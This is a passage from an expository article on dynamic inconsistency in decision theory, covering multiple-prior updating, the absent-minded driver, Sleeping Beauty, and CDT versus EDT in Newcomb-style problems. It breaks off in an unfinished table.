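At the start, the agent ranks plan black first. When it learns that the ball is not yellow, it conditions each prior in its set on that fact, which economists call full Bayesian updating. A prior that gave black probability b now gives it b / (1/3 + b), which is 0 if the urn has no black balls. The worst-case probability of red is still 1/3, so the agent switches to red.

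The decomposition proof holds for each prior separately, but it fails when the agent takes the minimum over the priors. Before the news, a shortage of black balls did not matter to plan black, because every missing black ball was an extra yellow one and yellow also won. Once the agent knows that the ball is not yellow, the bet can win only if the ball is black. The worst prior for the bet is now one that made yellow very likely, even though the plan as a whole did well under that prior.

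*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) uses a version of this case with other colours and a narrower set of priors to show how general the conflict is. After learning "not yellow", an agent faces the same bet whether yellow would have won or lost. If it considers only what can still happen, it must choose the same colour in both cases. But its best plan was to choose black in one case and red in the other, so it must abandon its plan in one of them.

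### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

An agent that can foresee such a switch may respond in three ways, which Lotito traces through the literature in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. Strotz described the first two for people whose tastes change, and Edward McClennen developed the third in 1990.

A naive, or myopic, agent picks whatever plan looks best at each point and ignores its own future changes of mind. In the urn case, it starts with plan black and ends up betting on red. It can also lose money for certain. Suppose it holds a ticket that pays 1 if the ball is red or yellow. It values this ticket at 1/3 and a ticket for black or yellow at 2/3, so it will pay a dealer 0.2 to exchange the first for the second. If it then learns that the ball is not yellow, it values the new ticket at 0 and the old one at 1/3, so it pays another 0.1 to change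 back and ends up with its original ticket and 0.3 less money. If the ball is yellow, both tickets pay 1 and it has wasted 0.2.

A sophisticated agent predicts what it will do later and picks the best plan among those it would carry out. Here it knows that it will bet on red, so only plan red is available, with a value of 1/3. Unless it can bind itself, it refuses the dealer's first exchange. It would accept 0.5 in place of the whole game, whereas the naive agent would decline because it values the game at 2/3.

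The sophisticated agent would still prefer plan black if it could commit to it. If a device that locked in the bet on black cost c whatever happened, the locked plan would be worth 2/3 − c, so the agent should pay up to 1/3 for the device. It should also pay up to 1/3 to place its bet before hearing the news. Good's theorem, that free evidence never lowers the value of a decision, therefore fails for this agent.

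A resolute agent adopts plan black and carries it out because it sticks to its first evaluation, even though red has the better worst case after the agent updates. It therefore does not need a binding device and will not pay to avoid the new information.

Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, distinguishes two uses of binding devices. Someone who cannot stop drinking once he has started might throw away his bottles to help him abstain, which is the best plan he expects to be able to follow. He might instead get outside help to drink a little and then stop, which is the plan he prefers. She counts only the first as sophisticated and assigns the second to the resolute approach. By that classification, an agent that pays to lock in black is using a binding device to carry out a resolute plan it could not follow unaided. She also notes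 that a binding device changes the decision tree, so its availability is an extra assumption about the problem.

The three responses stem from a conflict between three principles: dynamic consistency, consequentialism and reduction. Reduction requires an agent to rank plans exactly as it would rank one-off acts with the same outcomes. Building on theorems by Peter Hammond, Etchart-Vincent reports that an agent with well-behaved preferences over lotteries that satisfies consequentialism and reduction is dynamically consistent only if it also satisfies the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under that axiom, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which one the agent prefers. Hanany and Klibanoff cite similar results for acts without known probabilities. An agent that ranks acts by their worst case must therefore give up one of the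 three principles, unless it restricts the beliefs it may start with.

### Widening the set of priors

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider took the route of restricting beliefs in 2003. Their condition, rectangularity, concerns the way an agent may combine the priors in its set. Let E be the event that the agent will learn about. The set C is rectangular if, for any three priors P<sub>1</sub>, P<sub>2</sub> and P<sub>3</sub> in C, it also contains the prior Q for which

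Q(F) = P<sub>3</sub>(E) × P<sub>1</sub>(F | E) + P<sub>3</sub>(not E) × P<sub>2</sub>(F | not E), for every event F.

The agent may thus use one prior for the probability of each piece of news and other priors for its beliefs after that news arrives. It can then find the worst case in each branch separately and combine the results, so a form of the decomposition argument works again.

The urn's set of priors, C, is not rectangular. The prior with no yellow balls gives "not yellow" a probability of 1. The prior with no black balls gives red a probability of 1 once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow. Combining the first prior's probability of "not yellow" with the second prior's conditional probability of red yields a prior under which the ball is certain to be red, and C contains no such prior.

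To make the set rectangular, the agent has to add every combination of this kind. Let m be the probability of "not yellow" and r the probability of red given that news. Each can now be anywhere from 1/3 to 1, whatever the other is. Plan black loses only if the ball is red, so it is worth 1 − mr, which is 0 at worst. Plan red loses only if the ball is black, so it is worth 1 − m(1 − r), which is 1/3 at worst. So plan red is best at the start, and it is still best after the news.

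The agent keeps its plan by ignoring its knowledge that 30 of the 90 balls are red. In the widened set, the probability of red is mr, which runs from 1/9 to 1, so the agent has to plan as if there could be as few as 10 red balls or as many as 90. It would value a simple bet on red at 1/9. It also no longer shows the pattern of choices that motivated the set of priors, since it now prefers red even when yellow also wins.

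*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) warns that the term "rectangular" can mislead, because a set is rectangular only relative to a particular sequence of information. The widened urn set, for example, is rectangular for news about yellow, but an agent that expected to hear whether the ball was black would need another set. Some priors in the widened set give black a probability of 0, and others make red as unlikely as 1/7 once black is ruled out. Combining these would give yellow a probability of 6/7, but the widened set allows at most 2/3. If the agent expected no news at all, it could keep the original set. Its beliefs about the contents of the urn would therefore depend on what it expected to be told about the ball.

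Statisticians who guard against the worst case face the same choice. The procedure with the best guarantee before the data arrive may recommend something unattractive afterward. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) proposes criteria that avoid this. The statistician fixes a single probability distribution over the possible data. For each data set she might see, she also fixes the set of beliefs she expects to use. She then chooses as if an opponent will pick the worst of those beliefs after the data appear.

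Suppose we apply this idea to the urn and set the probability of "not yellow" at 2/3. If the agent expects to use the fully updated set afterwards, plan black is worth 1/3 + 2/3 × 0 = 1/3 and plan red is worth 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. The agent again chooses red from the start, and the implied probability of red now ranges from 2/9 to 2/3. The distortion is smaller than before, but the agent must adopt a precise probability for yellow that nothing in the problem supports. The criterion does not require the sets of beliefs to come from a prior. They may be confidence regions, for example, and a statistician who starts from these has no original set of priors to distort.

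### Letting the plan shape the update

An agent that wants to keep its original priors can change how it updates them. Maximum likelihood updating, a familiar rule, discards every prior except those that gave the observed event the highest probability. After "not yellow", only the prior with no yellow balls remains. It gives black 2/3 and red 1/3, so the agent sticks to plan black. But if yellow had been a losing colour, the agent's best plan would have been red, and the same update would have made it switch to black, so the rule moves the inconsistency to that version of the problem.

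*Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (Cheng, 2021) proposes a compromise that does no better. The agent shrinks its set of priors by a fraction α towards those that gave the news the highest probability, and then conditions. For the urn, this raises the lowest value of b from 0 to 2α/3, and the worst case for black after the news becomes 2α / (1 + 2α). The worst case for red is 1/3, so the agent bets on red in both versions when α is below 1/4, bets on black in both when α is above 1/4, and is indifferent when α is exactly 1/4. Because the agent obeys consequentialism, no value of α could make it prefer different colours in the two versions.

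Hanany and Klibanoff give up consequentialism by having the agent use its plan to decide which priors to update. The agent starts with the priors under which the planned act is at least as good as any alternative that differs only in the current branch. It applies Bayes' rule to at least one of these, and it may also update other priors that rate the planned act no lower. When yellow wins and the plan is black, the largest set it can use contains the priors with at least 30 black balls. After updating, the worst-case chance of winning is 1/2 for black and 1/3 for red, so the agent keeps its plan. When yellow loses and the plan is red, it updates the priors with at most 30 black balls, and red has the better worst case.

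In this simple case, a single belief that red and black are equally likely would support both plans, but only by making the agent indifferent. Hanany and Klibanoff add a third option to show that one set of beliefs cannot always support both plans. In this urn, the third option could be a sure payment of 0.6 if the ball is not yellow. Both best plans stay the same, because before the news this option is worth 0.6 when yellow wins, less than plan black's 2/3, and 0.2 when yellow loses, less than plan red's 1/3. After the news, every updated prior must now give black a probability of at least 0.6 for the agent to keep plan black when yellow wins, and at most 0.4 for it to keep plan red when yellow loses, so no set of beliefs can support both plans.

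Two agents with the same priors, the same evidence and the same remaining options can therefore end up with beliefs that have nothing in common, only because one of them would have won on yellow. An observer cannot rely on such beliefs to show what the evidence supports. Hanany and Klibanoff also prove that the update must depend on the options the agent could have chosen as well as the one it chose. Their guarantee covers only the chosen plan, and no rule that leaves the agent with an ordinary set of priors can also preserve its ranking of all the feasible alternatives. The update's dependence on the available options is not a great practical obstacle, since Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom (2011), in *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs*, supply algorithms they describe as easy to implement. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* extends the approach to other models of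 ambiguity, including rules that minimise the worst regret.

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents whose environment is too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe exactly, uses a related method. Its agents also rank policies by their worst case. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* lists dynamic consistency among the first requirements for an update rule and reports that its authors could find no good rule for plain sets of environments. They therefore attached an extra number to each probability function. As Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain, this number stores the value of branches that observation has closed. If the agent was following plan g and observes E, the value of an act f under prior P becomes

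P(E) × EU<sub>P</sub>(f | E) + P(not E) × EU<sub>P</sub>(g | not E).

The agent takes the minimum of this sum over its priors and then rescales the results, which does not affect their order. With one prior, the second term is the same for every act, so the rule reduces to conditioning. With several priors, the second term can change which prior is worst. Suppose the agent learns "not yellow" in the version where yellow wins. Under the prior with no black balls, the bet on black is worth nothing in the open branch, but 2/3 carries over from the yellow branch. The total for black is 2/3 under every prior, while the total for red falls to 1/3 under the prior with no yellow balls, so the agent bets on black. If yellow loses, nothing carries over and the agent bets on red.

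This update is therefore plan-dependent, since the agent's choice depends on a closed branch that it can no longer affect. Unlike Hanany and Klibanoff's rules, the update discards no priors, and it depends on what the plan would have yielded in the closed branch but not on the other options. This is possible because the agent no longer holds an ordinary set of probabilities after updating, whereas Hanany and Klibanoff require it to. The sum is the value that the agent would have given beforehand to doing f if E and g otherwise, so the agent's ranking of all such acts doesn't change.

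Aryal and colleagues implemented the theory only for problems without multi-step planning, so their experiments do not test whether an agent keeps its plans. They do show some benefits and drawbacks of worst-case reasoning. In one experiment, an agent repeatedly chose between two arms of a gambling machine, and in "risky" worlds it sometimes lost 1,000 by choosing the better-paying arm. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a catastrophe rate of 4%, the same as a Bayesian agent with the right prior, while a Bayesian agent that started out 99% confident of safety had a rate of 65%. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median shortfall from the best policy was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right prior.

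### Aversion to risk

The same conflict arises when an agent knows all the probabilities but does not weigh outcomes in proportion to them. In one version of Allais's problem, an agent first chooses between a sure $1 million and a lottery of 100 tickets in which one pays nothing, ten pay $5 million and 89 pay $1 million. It then chooses between two other 100-ticket lotteries. In one, 11 tickets pay $1 million and the rest pay nothing. In the other, ten tickets pay $5 million and the rest pay nothing. Many people take the sure million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second.

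Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows this pattern. The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose the function squares the probability and the three prizes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. In the first choice, the sure million is worth 1 and the lottery is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901. In the second, the chance of $1 million is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and the chance of $5 million is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02.

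The agent may instead learn, before it chooses, whether the winning ticket is one of the 89 for which its options pay the same. If it is not, the agent faces the same decision in both problems, between a sure million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. It values the gamble at (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so it abandons its plan to take the sure million. Mark Machina's solution was to evaluate the remaining options as parts of the original plan, taking into account outcomes that can no longer occur. The infra-Bayesian update applies the same idea to sets of priors.

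### Whether the inconsistency is a fault

Critics have cited dynamic inconsistency and aversion to free information as evidence that such preferences are irrational. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, reply that the preferences can rest on a reasonable concern with chances, and that an agent who has this concern need not be inconsistent. Before the news, plan black offers a known chance of 2/3. After "not yellow", the chance of winning with black is anywhere from 0 to 2/3. A person who prefers known chances then no longer has her reason to prefer black, so she can sensibly change her mind. If she is sophisticated, she will anticipate this and plan to bet on red from the start.

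This solution keeps consequentialism and gives up reduction. The agent prefers black if it must bet without news and red if it will hear the news first, though each bet pays out on the same balls in both cases. Bradley and Stefánsson, following Brian Hill, think reduction fails here because the agent in the second case knows it will learn something relevant to the ambiguity before it acts. They see little reason to be resolute here, since a resolute agent would ignore a change in its information that it had foreseen.

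Hanany and Klibanoff, by contrast, hold that the chance to wait and learn whether the ball is yellow does not essentially change the problem, because the choice of colour matters only if it is not yellow. This is a serious difficulty for Bradley and Stefánsson, because the agent could have supposed from the start that the ball was not yellow and compared red and black on that basis. They can answer that supposing something is different from knowing it, and that the agent cares about the chance it actually faces when it acts. The disagreement is then about whether an agent should care about its chance of winning at the outset or at the moment of choice.

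An agent that sticks to black wins two thirds of the time, however many black balls the urn contains. An agent that switches wins a third of the time if there are 60 black balls, two thirds of the time if there are 30, and always if there are none. Switching therefore gives up a guaranteed two-thirds chance of winning, but it does not do worse in every urn. Only the naive agent, which pays for exchanges that it will reverse, is certain to end up worse off.

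Bradley and Stefánsson do not think that agents should always revise their plans in this way. In a case based on an example by Peter Diamond, someone can give a good to one person outright or, at a small cost, toss a coin to decide which of two others receives it. She prefers the coin because it shares out the chances. After it lands, she could still avoid the cost by giving the good to the first person. They say she should keep to the plan, because abandoning it would destroy the fairness she had already achieved. They find no comparable lasting benefit in the urn case. They again reject reduction in Allais's problem, because someone who wants to eliminate risk or regret will take the sure million after the news and should plan to do so. That answer does not fit every risk-averse agent. The agent with squared probabilities prefers the gamble once the 89 tickets are ruled out, so if it cannot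 bind itself, sophistication requires it to plan for the gamble even though it would rather commit to the sure million.

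## Forgetting and not knowing how far one has got

The decomposition proof assumed that the agent remembers what it has learned and done. In the extreme case, an agent forgets whether it has already made the choice it now faces. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, call this absentmindedness. They argue that it can make an agent want to abandon its best plan even though its preferences haven't changed and it has learned nothing new.

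### The absent-minded driver

A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he has to spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he comes to one he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other.

He therefore cannot plan to do different things at the two exits. A plan to exit gets him 0 and a plan to continue gets him 1. He does better if he leaves the choice to chance, with a fresh draw each time. If he continues with probability p, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

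4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Randomising helps him only because he is absentminded. Isbell showed in 1957 that, without absentmindedness, some plan without randomising is always at least as good as any plan with it. The decomposition proof fails here because the same p applies at both exits, so the plan's value does not split into a separate share for each choice.

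Suppose the driver is following this plan and comes to an exit. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so Piccione and Rubinstein give him a probability of 3/5 of being at the first and 2/5 of being at the second. He now considers a new p for this exit and any later one. At the first exit, the new p is worth 4p − 3p². At the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. The average is

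(3/5)(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p².

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, while keeping to p = 2/3 gives 1.6. He seems to have a reason to halve his chance of continuing, although he knew in the bar that he would come to an exit and has learned nothing since.

A driver who always took this advice would reset p to 1/3 at the first exit, drive the whole route with that value, and average 1 instead of 4/3. He would not be satisfied with 1/3 either, because a driver who expects to use it should assign probability 3/4 to being at the first exit, and would then prefer p = 1/2. The only value he would not want to change is 4/9, which averages 32/27, or about 1.19. So the only plan that is stable by this test is not the best one. Piccione and Rubinstein think that committing to the best plan is obviously the right rule, but they have no firm view on what is wrong with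 the reasoning at the exit.

### What the driver controls

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny any inconsistency. In their view, a driver at one exit decides only what to do there. He knows he will reason the same way at the other exit, but he cannot control what he does there. He should therefore hold the probability of continuing at the other exit fixed at 2/3 and compare exiting with continuing at this one. Exiting is worth (2/5) × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 at the first exit, since he will then go home with probability 1/3 and to the motel with probability 2/3, and 1 at the second. The average is (3/5) × 2 + (2/5) × 1 = 1.6. The driver is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon his plan.

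The tie is no coincidence. If the driver expects to continue with probability p, continuing gains him 4 − 3p at the first exit and loses him 3 at the second, which he reaches p times as often. Continuing is therefore better than exiting by

(4 − 6p) / (1 + p).

The numerator is the slope of 4p − 3p², so the driver is indifferent exactly where a small change in p would not change the plan's value. *The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion note by Aumann, Hart and Perry, calls the agreement between planning and acting a general phenomenon. Piccione and Rubinstein had themselves proved that an optimal plan always passes this test, which they call modified multiself consistency because it treats the agent at each point as a separate self. In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) extended the test to games with several players and proved that every finite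 game has an equilibrium that passes it.

In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) accept this as one reasonable view of control but not the only one. They argue that if the driver changes his mind at one exit, he has evidence that he will do the same at the next, because the circumstances will be identical. They make a similar complaint about *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, in which Gilboa recasts the problem so that no agent faces the same choice point twice on one route. His version has two agents who are equally likely to reach an exit first. Its only symmetric equilibrium is the driver's best plan, but it also has an equilibrium in which one agent exits and the other continues. That equilibrium has an expected payoff of 2, which a single absentminded driver cannot achieve.

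Piccione and Rubinstein also propose a test in which the driver can control his later behaviour. A program computes the best p, and at each exit he types Y to accept it or N to switch to another p from then on. If the best p is 2/3 and the alternative is 1/3, a driver who thinks he has always typed Y before will calculate that typing N is worth 1.8 and typing Y 1.6.

But the N key gives him plans that he did not have in the original problem, since pressing it at the first exit also settles what happens at the second. Suppose he plans to type N with probability e at each prompt. The plan is then worth

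4/3 + e/3 − (2/3)e²,

which is highest at e = 1/4, where it equals 1.375. If he makes this plan in the bar, he will be indifferent between the keys when he comes to an exit. Typing N every time would again be worth only 1. As with the binding devices in the previous section, the device changes the decision tree, and once the driver takes the new tree into account his best plan is stable again. Without such a device, he cannot obtain the 1.8. It would require him to change p at the second exit after having left it alone at the first, where he faced the same choice and reasoned in the same way.

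The question of control also arises for agents that forget without being absentminded. Suppose an agent sees a fair coin land and can stop or go on. If it goes on, it forgets how the coin landed and has to guess. Stopping pays 2 after heads and 0 after tails. A correct guess pays 3 for heads and 4 for tails, and a wrong guess pays 0. The best plan is to stop after heads, and to go on after tails and guess tails, for an expected payoff of 3. When the agent sees heads, it would rather go on and guess heads, which would pay 3 instead of 2. But by the time it guesses, it will have forgotten how the coin landed, and it will guess tails as planned.

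Piccione and Rubinstein discuss a problem of this form. Pierpaolo Battigalli objected that an agent cannot plan to change a later choice if it will have no sign at that point that it left the plan. They replied that an agent may be able to remember a conclusion after forgetting the reasons for it, just as an officer in the field may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still able to tell them whether to fire. That is true, but an agent with this ability has a better plan from the start, which is to go on in both cases and remember which call to make. This plan is worth 3.5. Here too, the agent wants to leave its plan only if it assumes less control when planning than it does later.

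### Thirders and halfers

The driver's indifference also depends on the 3/5 probability he assigns to being at the first exit. This is a self-locating belief, a belief about where one is in a sequence of events. The standard test case for such beliefs is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and experimenters toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first awakening before the second. When she wakes, how probable should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

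Thirders answer 1/3, because in a long series of experiments a third of the awakenings would follow heads. Halfers answer 1/2, because Beauty knew she would wake at least once and has learned nothing about the coin. The general thirder rule gives each position a credence proportional to the number of times the agent expects to be in it. A general halfer rule, double halving, leaves the probability of each complete course of events unchanged as long as it contains the agent's present observation, and divides that probability equally among the positions in it that match the observation. The name distinguishes the rule from David Lewis's version, in which Beauty should raise her credence in heads to 2/3 if she learns this is her first awakening.

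For the driver who continues with probability 2/3, thirding gives the 3/5 probability of being at the first exit used above. Double halving gives 1/3 + (1/2)(2/3) = 2/3. If he holds his behavior at the other exit fixed, continuing is worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so he departs from his plan.

Under either rule, Beauty can also accept bad bets if she uses the wrong decision theory. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a bet, offered at every awakening, that wins 1.1 after heads and loses 1 after tails. Before she sleeps, accepting it every time is worth 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.45, because she would lose twice after tails. A second bet loses 3 after heads and wins 1 after tails, so accepting it every time is worth −0.5. If Beauty follows CDT, she counts only the current bet. If she follows EDT, she treats accepting now as evidence that she also accepts at the other awakening, so she counts both bets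 after tails.

| Decision theory and belief rule | Value of the first bet on waking | Value of the second bet on waking | Driver's chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with thirding | −0.30 | −0.33 | 0.67 |
| CDT with double halving | 0.05 | −1.00 | 0.74 |
| EDT with thirding | −0.97 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| EDT with double halving | −0.45 | −0.50 | 0.67 |

Beauty's best plan is to decline both bets, and the driver's is to continue two thirds of the time. Beauty follows her plan only if she counts the extra awakening after tails exactly once. With CDT and thirding she counts it in her credences, and with EDT and double halving she counts it in the stakes. With CDT and double halving she doesn't count it at all, so she accepts the first bet. With EDT and thirding she counts it in both, so she accepts the second.

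A bookmaker can turn the first mistake into a sure loss. On Sunday, the bookmaker offers Beauty a bet that loses her 1.2 after heads and wins her 1.3 after tails, so its expected value to her is 0.05. If she takes it and then accepts the first bet in the table whenever she wakes, she loses a total of 0.1 after heads and 0.7 after tails.

These results hold beyond the two examples. Piccione and Rubinstein's theorem says that a plan which is best ex ante is always permissible for an agent that combines CDT with thirding. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed in 2022 that the same is true of EDT with double halving. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, study the two pairings as alternatives to ex ante optimality. We therefore cannot use bets to decide between thirding and halving unless the decision theory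 is already settled. This may be one reason the dispute that Conitzer describes in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* has lasted so long. Conitzer has also constructed a Dutch book against Beauties who follow EDT, whichever belief rule they use. It involves awakenings that look different but are symmetrical, so a choice at one is evidence about the choice at the other.

A plan that causal decision theory (CDT) permits need not be the best one. Suppose an agent chooses left or right, forgets its choice and then chooses again. Choosing right both times is best, choosing left both times is second best, and a mismatch is worst. If the agent expects to choose left both times, it cannot gain by changing either choice alone, so a CDT agent may keep to the worse plan.

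Finding the best plan can also be hard. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) reports that deciding whether any plan reaches a given value is NP-complete, even when every plan that falls short does so by a clear margin, so no efficient general method is known. A plan that passes the CDT test is easier to look for, and *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) reports that one always exists. The driver's formula suggests why, since the test only checks whether small changes would improve the plan and does not compare it with every alternative.

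### Being inside the prediction

The driver's two choices match because the same man makes both, and he does not remember the first when he makes the second. The LessWrong wiki's entry *absent minded driver dilemma* points out that this requires no outside predictor. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor links the agent's choice to the contents of the box. But if the predictor predicts by simulating the agent, the agent is in a similar position to the driver, because it cannot tell whether it is the original or the simulation.

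Suppose Mary's predictor, who is right 90% of the time, runs a simulation of her with probability 0.8 and otherwise tosses a fair coin. If the Mary now choosing is the simulation, taking box A alone puts $10 in the box for the real Mary. If she is the real Mary, it costs her $1. By the thirder rule, she is the simulation with probability 0.8/1.8 = 4/9. If she cares about the real Mary's payoff either way, taking A alone is better by (4/9) × $10 − (5/9) × $1, or about $3.90. Under CDT she should therefore take only box A, although she should have taken both boxes when she was sure she was the real Mary.

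The belief rule matters when the predictor is less reliable. CDT with thirding favours taking A alone when the predictor is more than 55% reliable, the same threshold as for EDT, but with double halving the threshold is about 59%. If the predictor is 57% reliable, Mary should take both boxes under CDT with double halving, although that policy is worth 5.3 when evaluated before the prediction and taking A alone is worth 5.7.

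Several writers had suggested this defence of one-boxing. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask whether it works for every problem in which other parts of the world depend on the agent's policy. They call these parts dependants. A dependant may be a predictor or a twin who reasons as the agent does. If the agent performs an act with probability p, the dependant performs it with probability F(p), where F is the dependence function. For Mary's predictor, F(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

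In the simplest construction, each dependant runs some number of simulations of the agent and acts on the results. The agent is then linked to the world only through exact copies of itself, as the driver is, so the theorem about CDT and thirding applies. This construction is possible exactly when F can be written as a polynomial with no negative coefficients in the probabilities of the agent's acts.

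Their main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora has to choose twice, with her memory erased in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. She believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate each time with probability

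F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora might run three simulations of Dorothea at each awakening, then do what the majority did with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. There would be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so by thirding Dorothea is the real one with probability 1/7. If she is real, cooperating lowers her payoff by 2. If she is a simulation, her cooperation may tip a majority and so make Theodora more likely to cooperate. When Dorothea cooperates with probability p and Theodora cooperates with probability F(p) at each awakening, Dorothea's ex ante value is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)², which is highest at p ≈ 0.88. At that point a CDT agent with these beliefs is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so it can carry out the best policy.

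Many dependence functions are not polynomials. In a second version of the example, F involves a square root, so no finite number of simulations reproduces it exactly. Cooper and colleagues show that simulations can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, and that the best policies of the approximate problems approach the best policies of the real one. If F is differentiable, a simulation model can also match F's value and slope at the policy the agent expects to follow. This is enough for CDT, because a CDT agent considers changing only one act while its policy stays fixed everywhere else.

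They then propose Generalised Generalised Thirding, which does without simulations. The agent's credence in being a given dependant depends on how often that dependant acts and how strongly its policy responds to the agent's. For Mary's predictor, setting the strength of response to 0.8, the slope of F, again gives 4/9. Their central theorem is that if F is differentiable, a CDT agent with these beliefs can accept a policy exactly when no small shift towards any act would improve it to first order. The best ex ante policy always meets this condition.

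The theorem shows that CDT permits the best policy, but CDT may also permit worse ones, so some further rule would have to select the best. Dorothea can accept always defecting, which is worth about 2.08, compared with 2.19 for the best policy. She can even accept her worst policy, cooperating with probability 0.36, which is worth about 1.68. The slope is zero there, so she is indifferent between her acts and has no reason to change.

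If F jumps, the approach can fail altogether. Cooper and colleagues prove that in some discontinuous problems, no reasonable theory of self-locating beliefs lets a CDT agent accept the best policy. A reasonable theory here gives some credence to being any exact copy of the agent that may exist, and none to being in a situation that cannot arise. It also allows that if the agent is such a copy, choosing an act makes that act more likely.

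The copies must also randomise independently. Suppose an agent can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, and a predictor simulates the agent and puts $3 in the box that the simulation does not take. If the simulation takes neither, the predictor puts the money in a box at random. With independent draws, the best policy is to pick a box at random, which is worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50. If the draws always match, the agent can never find the money, and its best policy is to take neither box. But if the real agent holds the simulation's act fixed, one box always has at least an even chance of containing $3. Under CDT, the agent should therefore pay as long as it gives some credence to being the real agent.

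A causal decision theorist may also reject the standard that the theorem uses. Cooper and colleagues rank policies as EDT would, by what the agent would expect conditional on having each one. Suppose the predictor bases his prediction on Mary's genes. No commitment Mary makes as an adult can change her genes. If she ranks policies by their causal effects, she would therefore still plan to take both boxes, and the theorem gives her no reason to rank them as EDT does instead.

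Mary also needs a reason to think that she might be part of a prediction. If the predictor runs a detailed simulation, she has an ordinary reason, since she cannot tell whether she is the simulated Mary or the real one. Cooper and colleagues suggest that even without a simulation, she might treat anything certain to act as she does as an exact copy of herself. This is harder to accept if the predictor uses a genetic test, because the prediction may involve nothing that resembles a person making a choice. The credences of Generalised Generalised Thirding then come only from the slope of the dependence function, and the main reason to adopt them is that they support the policy Mary would have chosen in advance.

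## Foreseeable regret when someone has predicted the choice

In Newcomb's problem, Mary's choice is evidence about what is in box A, much as the absent-minded driver's choice at one exit is evidence about his choice at the other. If she follows EDT, this evidential link is enough for her to foresee changing her mind, even if she forgets nothing and updates perfectly.

### Desire Reflection

A conditioning agent's present credence equals the average of the credences it expects to have later. Desire Reflection, as Arntzenius formulates it, requires the same of desirability:

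Des<sub>1</sub>(X) = E<sub>1</sub>(Des<sub>2</sub>(X)).

Here Des<sub>1</sub>(X) is how desirable X is to the agent now, Des<sub>2</sub>(X) is how desirable it will be to the agent later, and E<sub>1</sub> is an average weighted by the agent's present credences. Some philosophers doubt that strengths of desire at different times are comparable, so Arntzenius requires only that the equation hold for some permissible choice of scales.

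Arntzenius's first argument is a money pump. A stand outside your door will bring you orange juice each morning unless you change the order. Today you would pay 10 cents to switch the order for the day after tomorrow to coffee, but you know that tomorrow you will be willing to pay 10 cents to switch it back. The merchant can charge you for both changes, leaving you with the original order and 20 cents less. A sophisticated agent would foresee this and refuse the first change. Arntzenius accepts that this refusal is coherent, but he still finds the predictable reversal worrying, much as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A is worrying even if one never trades.

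Arntzenius's case against EDT needs only a weaker principle, Weak Desire Reflection, which requires that conditioning on new evidence never by itself make the equation fail. Changes of taste, like the one in the coffee example, are therefore irrelevant. To support the principle, Arntzenius imagines a friend who started with your beliefs and shares your utilities. The friend learns something he may not tell you, but he may advise you what to do. Surely you should take his advice. A future self who differs from you only in having more evidence is in the same position, so you should trust her assessment too.

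### Mary sees the boxes too late

In Arntzenius's test case, Mary types her choice into a computer, and an hour later the game-master reads it and pays her. During that hour, she sees what is in the boxes. By then she is not completely certain what she typed, so she can still ask how good it would be to have typed each answer.

If box A is empty, having taken A alone is worth 0 and having taken both is worth 1. If it holds $10, the values are 10 and 11. So if Mary takes A alone, she will wish she had the extra dollar whatever she sees, and she knows this before she types. But at that point she values taking A alone at 9 and taking both at 2.

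To compare the present values with the later ones, let q be her initial credence that she will take A alone. The predictor is 90% reliable, so her credence that A holds $10 is 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), or 0.1 + 0.8q. The average later value is therefore 1 + 8q for taking A alone and 2 + 8q for taking both. The last row of the table uses q = 0.5.

| | A alone | Both |
|---|---|---|
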